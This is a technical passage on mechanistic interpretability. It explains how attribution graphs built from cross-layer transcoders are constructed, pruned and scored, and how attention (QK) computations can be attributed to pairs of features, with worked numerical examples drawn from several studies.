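A simple way to test a CLT is to replace all the MLPs with it and run the model. In this replacement model, attention works as usual, but every layer receives the CLT's reconstructions instead of the real MLP outputs. An error in an early layer therefore changes the inputs to features in later layers. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts.

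Barez and colleagues describe this result as a match on about half of prompts from the Pile, which understates the difficulty of the test. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded many easy predictions. The replacement model probably does better on ordinary text, but on harder tokens the features alone often fail to reproduce the original model's choice.

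### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs. In the local model, they fix the patterns and divisors at these values and add a constant to each reconstructed MLP output so that it matches the recorded one. If an entry of the recorded output is 10 and the CLT reconstructs it as 8, they add 2.

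With these corrections, every activation and logit of the local model matches the original on that prompt. The match doesn't measure the quality of the CLT, because even a CLT with no active features would match, with the corrections supplying every MLP output. On a different prompt, the corrections would generally be wrong. If the real output is 4 and the CLT gives 6, the right correction is −2, but the local model still adds the 2 from the original prompt and gets 8.

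The attribution graph for the prompt has four types of nodes: token embeddings, active features, the corrections (called error nodes), and likely next tokens. A feature that is active at several positions has a node at each one. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since the CLT doesn't explain where the corrections come from.

Error nodes can hide the computation a researcher wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features involved in the refusal. The prompt was very unlike normal text, and the CLT probably reconstructs such text poorly.

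### What one edge adds up

An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Take a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ with activation $a_s$, and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$ with encoder vector $e_t$. If $d_s^\ell$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, the edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_\ell\, d_s^{\ell} .$$

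The matrix $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It gives the effect of a change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and the source's position on the stream that the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors fixed when they compute it, so the effect can travel only through attention heads and the residual stream. They show that it is a sum over paths,

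$$J_\ell = \sum_{p} \pi_p ,$$

where $\pi_p$ is the product of the steps on path $p$. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies by the identity, or passes through a head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$, which multiplies by $A^h_{ij} W_{OV}^h$. These are the same steps as in the expansion of an attention-only model, except that paths now begin and end at features as well as tokens.

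Suppose the two-position model from earlier has an MLP before head 1, another between the heads, and a third after head 2. A feature of the first MLP has an activation of 3 at position 1, with decoder weights of 1 for the first MLP's output and 2 for the second's. The target is a feature of the third MLP at position 2, with an encoder weight of −2. As before, head 1 multiplies by 2 and head 2 by −1, and position 2 attends to position 1 with a weight of 0.5 in head 1 and 0.25 in head 2.

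| Path from source to target | Factor from the heads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the first MLP, through head 1 | 1 | 3 × 1 × 1 × (−2) = −6 |
| Written by the first MLP, through head 2 | −0.25 | 3 × 1 × (−0.25) × (−2) = 1.5 |
| Written by the first MLP, through both heads | −1.25 | 3 × 1 × (−1.25) × (−2) = 7.5 |
| Written by the second MLP, through head 2 | −0.25 | 3 × 2 × (−0.25) × (−2) = 3 |
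| Edge | | 6 |

The graph shows a single edge of strength 6. It doesn't show that the two largest contributions, −6 and 7.5, almost cancel.

In a real model, an edge combines far more paths. If a model has twelve heads per layer and ten attention layers lie between two features, about 138 billion combinations of heads and bypasses connect them. Researchers don't need to list these paths, because one backward pass from the target computes all of its incoming edges. Training uses the same procedure to compute gradients.

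### The unpruned graph as a path expansion

The total input to a feature before JumpReLU is its preactivation. In the local replacement model it is the sum of the feature's incoming edges, apart from constant terms such as biases:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t} .$$

If a feature is active, JumpReLU leaves its preactivation unchanged, so we can replace its activation with the sum of its own incoming edges, and do the same for the features that feed it. Let $W$ be the matrix of edge weights between features per unit of activation, and let $b$ hold the direct input that each feature gets from token embeddings and error nodes. Then $h = b + Wh$, which gives

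$$h = b + Wb + W^2 b + W^3 b + \cdots$$

Each further term covers paths through one more feature than the last. The series ends because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. A logit expands the same way, since it is also a sum of incoming edges.

The unpruned graph is therefore a path expansion of the local replacement model. It includes every path from a token or an error node to the output, and the paths add up to the original model's logits on that prompt. This holds only for the recorded attention patterns, divisors and errors, and only while the same features stay active.

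Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In their graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for writing each word's first letter in the right place. These promote features for writing "DAG", which raise the "DAG" logit. The word features also affect the logit directly, through edges that pass through heads but no other features. "National" has little influence, possibly because it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

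### Why addition needs an intermediate step

A feature's preactivation is a sum, so a single step cannot compute every function, for the same reason that fixed skip-trigram contributions can't solve the earlier task with A, B, C and D. If each number contributes separately, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither sum is 5.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and promotes features for results ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. Together, these two routes favor 95. Ameisen and colleagues call the intermediate features lookup tables.

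We could interpret the same edges differently if the features had different labels. Addition is unusually easy to check because researchers can test every pair of two-digit numbers. But when Ameisen and colleagues labeled features from example texts alone, they sometimes got them wrong. For example, they labeled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed the feature's activations.

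### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, but some of the weights behind it are fixed. When a source and a target are at the same position, information can pass between them through the residual stream without going through a head. Apart from normalization, that contribution is the source's activation times a virtual weight,

$$V_{st} = e_t^{\top} \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},$$

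which is the same on every prompt. One could therefore try to draw a single graph for all prompts.

Millions of features share the same stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues call a weight interference if it connects features that never affect each other on real text. They examined 1,000 features of the 18-layer model's CLT on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests that a large weight is poor evidence of a real connection, although the sample could have missed the tokens where those connections matter.

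One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

This made the strongest connections of an example feature much easier to interpret. But some connections with tiny weights also scored highly, which shows that the score depends heavily on the activation statistics. The score also misses inhibition, because a feature that always prevents another from activating is never active at the same time as the other.

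Restricting the features to a narrow task works better. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could explain most virtual weights between the relevant features. For instance, lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both connect to features for results that end in 5.

### Pruning

With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

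1. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. Each target's incoming edges then sum to 1. Let $A$ now be the matrix of these shares.
2. They calculate how much each node influences every other node through paths of any length, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
3. They rank nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by those tokens' probabilities, and keep the top nodes that together account for up to 80 percent of the total.
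4. They repeat the calculation on the smaller graph, score each edge by its share times the influence of its target, and keep the edges that account for 98 percent of the total.

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 60 percent of a logit's input, the first feature's influence on the logit along that path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The formula for $B$ has the same form as the exact series $b + Wb + W^2b + \cdots$, but it leaves out the signs and sizes of the contributions, so it can rank nodes but can't reproduce a logit.

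Ameisen and colleagues chose the two thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source PyPI package for building attribution graphs, uses the same thresholds by default. It also defaults to tracing at most 7,500 feature nodes and enough possible next tokens to cover 95 percent of the probability, up to ten.

Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

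| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 makes the graph much easier to read and costs 0.17 in completeness. Halving it again costs another 0.12.

### Two scores for what the features explain

Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of path influence from tokens to the output that avoids error nodes. In a pruned graph, removed nodes count as errors.

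Suppose a logit takes 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. The feature takes 75 percent of its input from tokens and 25 percent from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to tokens, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Completeness gives partial credit for each step, so it is the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.75, about 0.78.

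On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with separate transcoders for each layer, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Longer chains of features give errors more places to enter, which lowers the replacement score but hardly changes completeness.

Scores from other projects vary. CLT-Forge reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The best transcoder in Cross-Layer TopK averaged a completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts. In the same comparison, the design with the worst reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. Cross-Layer TopK attributes this to that design's larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360 for the best design), which create more paths for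 influence that bypass error nodes.

A high replacement score also doesn't mean that the features could run the model by themselves. The graph uses feature activations from a run of the original model, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges a replacement model separately by how closely its predictions match the original's.

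### How pruning handles cancellation

Suppose three features feed a logit with edges of +5, −4.9 and +1. We leave out whatever activates the features to keep the example small. The edges sum to 1.1, which triples the odds of that token against any other. Their absolute values sum to 10.9, so their shares of that total are 45.9, 45.0 and 9.2 percent.

The published pseudocode ranks nodes by influence and keeps them as long as the running total of influence doesn't exceed the threshold. The first two features bring the total to 90.8 percent, and the third brings it to 100. A threshold of 95 percent removes the third feature, and the remaining edges add up to 0.1 instead of 1.1. The two large features nearly cancel, so pruning has dropped the feature responsible for most of the net effect.

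The remaining edges account for only 9 percent of the actual sum, but completeness doesn't reflect this. It is 0.91 because those edges make up 9.9 of the 10.9 units of absolute input.

At the default threshold of 0.8, the pruned graph contains only the +5 feature. A reader who took that feature's edge as the whole explanation would conclude that the features multiply the token's odds by about 148 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In this example, that would leave only the +5 feature even at a threshold of 0.95.

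Cancellation within an edge has the opposite effect. The algorithm sums each edge's paths before taking absolute values, so large paths that cancel disappear along with their edge, as in the edge-based methods described earlier. The pruned graph therefore depends partly on how the CLT divides the computation into features.

### Measuring the sum before and after pruning

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, checked directly whether the incoming edges still add up in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text. The model starts from noise and removes it in several steps. It processes text and image positions with separate weights but lets them attend to each other. Mazur and colleagues replaced MLPs in its first 16 layers with a separate transcoder for each layer and type of position. Their graphs explain the preactivation of one chosen feature instead of a logit.

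Before any edge is dropped, the contributions sum exactly to the target's preactivation minus a constant. Mazur and colleagues call this a conservation invariant, and they measure violations of it as a fraction of the correct total:

$$\delta = \frac{\big|\sum_s E_{s \to t} - (h_t - b_t)\big|}{|h_t - b_t|},$$

where $b_t$ collects the constant terms. In the example with +5, −4.9 and +1, dropping the last feature gives an error of 1/1.1, or 91 percent.

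Across 86 targets, pruning raised this error from an average of 7.86 to 12.38 percent for features at image positions, and from 5.14 to 9.13 percent for features at text positions. The error before pruning came mainly from contributions smaller than 0.001, which the procedure ignores but which add up over the many positions in an image. Pruning reduced the error on some targets because the edges it removed happened to offset those already missing.

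The averages also show where the rest of the preactivation comes from:

| Share of the preactivation minus constants (percent) | Image positions | Text positions |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the pruned graph | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Error nodes | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Input embeddings | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Missing before pruning | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4 | 5.8 |

For image positions, error nodes leave far more of the target unexplained than pruning does. These nodes include what the transcoders failed to reconstruct and features that the procedure didn't have enough compute to trace further. Mazur and colleagues conclude that such a graph accounts for roughly half of its target.

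None of the 86 pruned graphs had an error above 31 percent, so cancellation as severe as in the three-feature example didn't occur in this sample. This is encouraging, but the measurement covers only the edges that enter the target, and pruning also removes edges further back. The pruning rule is also milder than the one in the pseudocode for language models. It keeps every error node, and it includes the node that takes the running total past 80 percent, whereas the pseudocode stops before that node.

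The results also depend on the model. With the same settings, the mean error after pruning was 27.7 percent in FLUX.1[dev] and 62.3 percent in a third image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Pruning added only two or three percentage points in each case. Most of the error came from dividing by a small correct total. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, that total was below 2 in 45 of 80 graphs, so even a small omission caused a large relative error.

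Mazur and colleagues also sum each feature's edges across positions, since readers usually want to know which features matter rather than where. This preserves the total exactly. But if a feature raises the target from one position and lowers it from another, the combined edge can be small, so they store the graph with a map of where each feature is active.

### Running only the features that are left

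Another test is to keep only the selected features and see what the model predicts. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, did this with CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using the models to complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store". They ranked features by a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect instead of by path influence. Their faithfulness score is 0 if the selected features restore none of the original model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and 1 if they restore all of it.

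| Features kept per prompt | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

A set of 200 features is already a lot for a person to read, and on average it restored only about half of the preference. For Gemma, the scores varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of around 0.4. A readable selection of features can therefore leave out much of what produces a prediction, although these sets are not pruned attribution graphs, so the figures don't apply directly to those graphs.

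Chen and colleagues attribute part of the loss to features that matter only in combination. Suppose a later feature has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 from each of two earlier features. Either one alone leaves it inactive, but together they activate it with a value of 6. Restoring the two features one at a time therefore makes neither seem to matter. To account for this, they raised the scores of features just below the cutoff that worked well with features already selected. With 50 features, this raised faithfulness to 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma, but with 200 it made no difference. Interactions between pairs of features explain only a small part of what was missing.

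### Inactive features

An attribution graph normally contains only active features. This keeps it small, since a CLT has millions of features and only about a hundred are active at each position. But a model's answer can also depend on a feature staying inactive.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that promote saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Suppose a question contributes +2 to a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name contributes −5. The preactivation is −3, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. The graph therefore omits the name's suppression of that feature, which is one of the reasons the model answers.

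Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and look at features that are active in at least one of them. Researchers must guess which comparison will be informative, whereas the rest of the method needs no hypothesis in advance.

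The algebra also works for inactive features, because a preactivation is a sum of contributions whether or not it exceeds the threshold. Mazur and colleagues decompose preactivations partly for this reason. The practical problem is deciding which of the millions of inactive features to graph.

### From a pruned graph to a published diagram

The diagrams that most readers see are simpler than pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues merge features with similar roles into boxes called supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. They share a box because only the word's starting with D matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features.

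Some grouping is unavoidable because CLT features are often more specific than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs tended to have even more specific features, so improving the reconstruction can increase the grouping that a readable diagram needs.

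The researchers group features into boxes by hand, since no automatic method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The criteria vary with the claim a diagram is meant to support. Features may share a box because they respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. The box for Michael Jordan in one diagram includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. An arrow between two boxes is a weighted average over the features in the target box, so it doesn't give the effect of any single feature. Features that get more of their input from outside the box count for more in the average.

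Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behavior these final diagrams explain. They leave out features they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognize a prompt as a math problem, so a low score would partly reflect that choice. This is reasonable if a diagram is meant to highlight one mechanism for further testing. But the completeness figures apply to the pruned graphs and may not hold for the diagrams drawn from them.

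Researchers can score the diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions of both scores from Neuronpedia, a website where people can build and explore attribution graphs. These versions count only the features that someone has grouped. Reporting them next to a diagram would show how much influence its boxes carry, and researchers could list the features they left out on purpose. Because the scores measure shares of influence, they still would not show whether the contributions in the diagram add up to the model's logit.

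## Why the model attends where it does: the part attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they include a head's OV circuit but not its QK circuit. An edge can show that information passed from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the token the information came from.

On some prompts this omission hardly matters. But Ameisen and colleagues also found many prompts where choosing where to attend is the main step in the computation, and they call their graphs "essentially useless" for those prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though missing attention is only one reason for the failures. Researchers still build graphs with attention patterns held fixed, as in *Latent Planning Emerges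 with Scale* (2026).

### Two graphs that skip the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, "Sally" features at the first mention have direct edges to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote writing "Sally", so the graph traces the answer to the earlier occurrence of the word. That doesn't explain why the model copies "Sally" rather than another earlier word, such as "visiting". "Sally" is the right word to copy because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

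The 2021 algebra captured this match in the K-composition term of the induction head's score. Freezing attention replaces the whole score with its result, such as a weight of 0.9 on "Sally", so the term disappears. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that one could see this case as a step backward.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)". The same explanation would fit any question whose answer was B. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features are crucial. They guessed that the features attract attention to the correct option, from which a head then copies the letter, but they could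 not test this guess with the graph.

### Credit goes to pairs of features

Extending attribution graphs to explain why the model attends where it does takes a lot of computation, because an attention score is a quadratic form in the residual stream and so has to be attributed to pairs of features.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. If two positions each have 235 active features, they form 235 × 235 = 55,225 feature pairs for a single head. In a 100-token prompt, a head computes scores for 5,050 pairs of positions, which gives about 279 million feature pairs. Heads in early layers have fewer, since only features from the layers below can reach them.

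Expanding one head at a time can also mislead if a behavior is spread over several heads. Suppose one head puts half its attention on token A and half on token B, and its OV circuit adds 2 to a logit for either token, before weighting by attention. Another head puts half its attention on B and half on the first position, and its OV circuit subtracts 2 for B and writes nothing for the first position. After weighting by attention, the heads together add 1 for A and 0 for B, so they copy from A alone, although neither QK circuit singles out A. Researchers call this attention superposition.

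### Expanding the score in features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, carried out the expansion in spite of its size. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which describes the stream at position $i$ as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{i,m}\, v_m + b + \varepsilon_i .$$

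Here $a_{i,m}$ is the activation of feature $m$ and $v_m$ is its direction in the stream. Substituting this on both sides of the score gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_{i,m}\, a_{j,n}\, \big(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They add up to the score exactly, because the error terms include whatever the features don't describe. Ranking the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most.

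The structure is the same as in the earlier expansion of a second-layer score, with features in place of embeddings and head outputs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a similar formula and separates the pair weight $v_m^{\top} W_{QK} v_n$ from the activations. The pair weight is the same on every prompt, apart from normalization. Others had tried the approach before, for instance in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which examined how single features contribute to attention.

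### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining an edge also requires knowing which heads carried it. This is hard to find out in the attribution graphs described earlier, because each edge sums over a huge number of chains of heads.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by putting features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in one layer, but not through a chain of heads. If $s$ is a source feature at position $j$ and $t$ is a target feature at position $i$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ to the edge is

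$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ij} .$$

The head loading is the product of the activations, the OV factor and the attention weight. For example, if the activations are 3 and 2 and two heads each have an OV factor of 0.5, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give loadings of 2.7 and 0.3. A researcher would then look at the QK attributions of the head with the larger loading and trace the features in the largest terms back through the graph.

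This approach loses the linear edges that transcoders provide, because its edges also pass through the original MLPs. Kamath and colleagues use gradients through those MLPs, so an edge may describe only how the model responds to small changes around one prompt. They also tried adding features for the attention layers while keeping transcoders for the MLPs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

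### What the pairs show about "Aunt Sally"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers both parts of the induction circuit. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt" and writes the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mostly from query-side features for first names and key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores are raised partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

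The roles resemble those in the two-layer model, but the matching is more abstract. The heads that attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" respond to a name after a title, not just to whatever token comes before. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects these scores, although position must matter when a text contains several titled names.

The account was tested by changing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their keys. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the account because the change did not affect the information that the heads copy.

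But the test required changing roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start to do so. When they held the patterns of all other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. A diagram of the unmodified run would not include these backup heads, since they become active only after the intervention.

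One score can also contain several independent matches. Kamath and colleagues changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt at the second "Aunt Mary". With invented numbers, the main contributions to the attention on "Sue" look like this:

| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 |

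If the head compared a single property of the query with a single property of the key, each entry in the table would be a row factor times a column factor, so the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. Here the products are 12 and 0, so the head must make at least two separate comparisons. A diagram with one arrow labeled "match" would merge these comparisons. The real score is much more complex than this table because the query bias and general features for names also contribute to it.

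### Multiple choice, opposites and bananas

For the World War II question, the heads that carry the letter have large terms involving "correct answer" features on the key side. Some of these terms pair the features with the query bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. Others pair them with query features that indicate a multiple-choice question, which strengthens the tendency. Kamath and colleagues report that experiments weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C supported this mechanism.

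This confirms much of the earlier guess. The method explains how the model found the letter of the correct option, but only part of how it recognized 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features get input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question's words, but error nodes hide most of what happens between those positions.

When the model completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", the relevant heads respond to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead. Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

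The clearest case for the QK half is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that features on "banana" feed a "plausible properties" feature if the stated color is yellow, and a "discordant statements" feature if it is red. They had expected the model to work out a banana's color and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. The inputs from "banana" are mostly generic and don't explain why the two colors activate different features.

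The difference is in the heads that carry these inputs. Kamath and colleagues describe concordance heads, in which pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. The color determines which heads attend to "banana", and the OV circuits of those heads determine which feature becomes active. Freezing attention hides the color's role because the color acts through the query.

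Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of the concordance heads moved their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers separated by 5 raises the heads' score when the second number is 5 and lowers it when that number is 6.

The weights also fit this account. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. As with induction heads, positive eigenvalues suggest matching, but of related properties instead of identical tokens. Kamath and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary.

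### What a score still leaves out

QK attributions explain a head's attention scores but not its attention weights, which depend on how the scores compare across positions. A head may attend to "1945" because that position scores high or because the others score low. The method provides the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but a person has to look through them to find the competing positions that matter.

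Part of each score can be ignored, however. The 2026 study *Interactions between crosscoder features* splits queries and keys into an average and what is specific to each position. This gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \delta k_j + \delta q_i \cdot \bar k + \delta q_i \cdot \delta k_j .$$

The term $\bar q \cdot \delta k_j$ shows which tokens a head favors whatever the current token is, and the last term shows which particular pairs attract attention. The other two don't depend on the source position $j$, so they cancel in the softmax, as they did in the proof of rank collapse. (In models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, they can still vary with distance.)

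How many of the remaining pairs matter is an empirical question. In one example from the crosscoder study, the interactions were quite sparse, and a single pair of features was far stronger than any other. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) takes a different route and splits a score along the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(z_k \cdot x_j) .$$

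Here $u_k$ and $z_k$ are the paired directions that the head compares, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the comparison. A head with 64-dimensional queries and keys has at most 64 such terms, however many features are active. In a toy model with known features, a few terms dominated the score only when a feature pair of interest was present. In Pythia, scores for selected heads and token pairs generally became sparser during training. A sparse explanation may therefore exist in the cases a researcher cares about, even if most scores have none.

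*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also looks for a small number of directions, and finds some that represent categories and others that represent which items belong together. Parameter decomposition can also split attention scores into contributions from pairs of weight components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes each score as a sum over these pairs, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) identifies two components that strongly drive an induction head.

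### Replacing the attention layer

Another approach is to treat attention as transcoders treat MLPs and train a more readable substitute. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, describe training a layer with many heads to imitate one of the model's attention layers. To keep each head simple, they penalized

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

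where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The range of $\beta$ determines which behaviors share a head. If $\beta = 0.75$ and every singular value is 1, four unrelated skip-trigrams in one head have a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$, while four separate heads have a total penalty of 4, so splitting them lowers the penalty. An induction head with four matching directions and four copying directions also has a penalty of 8. Splitting it would take 16 heads, one for each combination, with a total penalty of 16, so keeping it whole keeps the penalty lower.

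The layer learned some recognizable skip-trigram and induction heads, but the results were messy. The researchers struggled to train it with many heads and suspect that the problem was their training setup rather than the idea.

Multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, worked better. Restricting every feature to a single head typically required two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error, which is moderate evidence for attention superposition. A single set of features trained on the values of two layers together needed only about half as many active features as separate sets did, which suggests that attention behaviors also spread across layers.

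These transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain how the patterns arise. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues tried QK diagonalization, which learns matched features for queries and keys and lets each query feature interact only with its matching key feature. A thousand features on each side then produce a thousand terms instead of a million. But the simplest version didn't reproduce the attention patterns well with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features did not help.

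He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed a replacement layer called Lorsa. Only some of its many heads are active at a time, and each head's OV circuit moves information along a single direction. They report that Lorsa finds cleaner and finer-grained versions of known behaviors such as induction. The 2025 version of the paper combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovers a clear induction graph, but that model was too limited to show more interesting behavior.

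Neuronpedia can now also apply the approach to a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, drawing graphs in which Lorsa replaces attention and transcoders replace the MLPs (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each attention node comes with the features that contributed most to its score, both in pairs and as "marginal" contributors.

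A feature's marginal contribution usually means its total contribution across all features on the other side. With 235 features on each side, this reduces 55,225 pairwise contributions to 470 totals. But contributions that cancel, such as +4 with one query feature and −4 with another, disappear from the totals, so a reader needs both lists.

### Training the model to attend to less

One can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes most attention weights exactly zero, whereas an ordinary softmax cannot produce exact zeros. In attribution graphs for a GPT-2 model trained this way, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions were needed to account for 90 percent of the attribution than in the original. In one case, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared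 with more than forty in the original.

This makes it much easier to find the heads behind an edge. It doesn't explain why those heads attend where they do, so we still need to expand their attention scores into pairs, though for far fewer heads and positions. Because the extra training changes the weights, a circuit found in the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the original GPT-2.

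## Testing whether a circuit is the model's own mechanism

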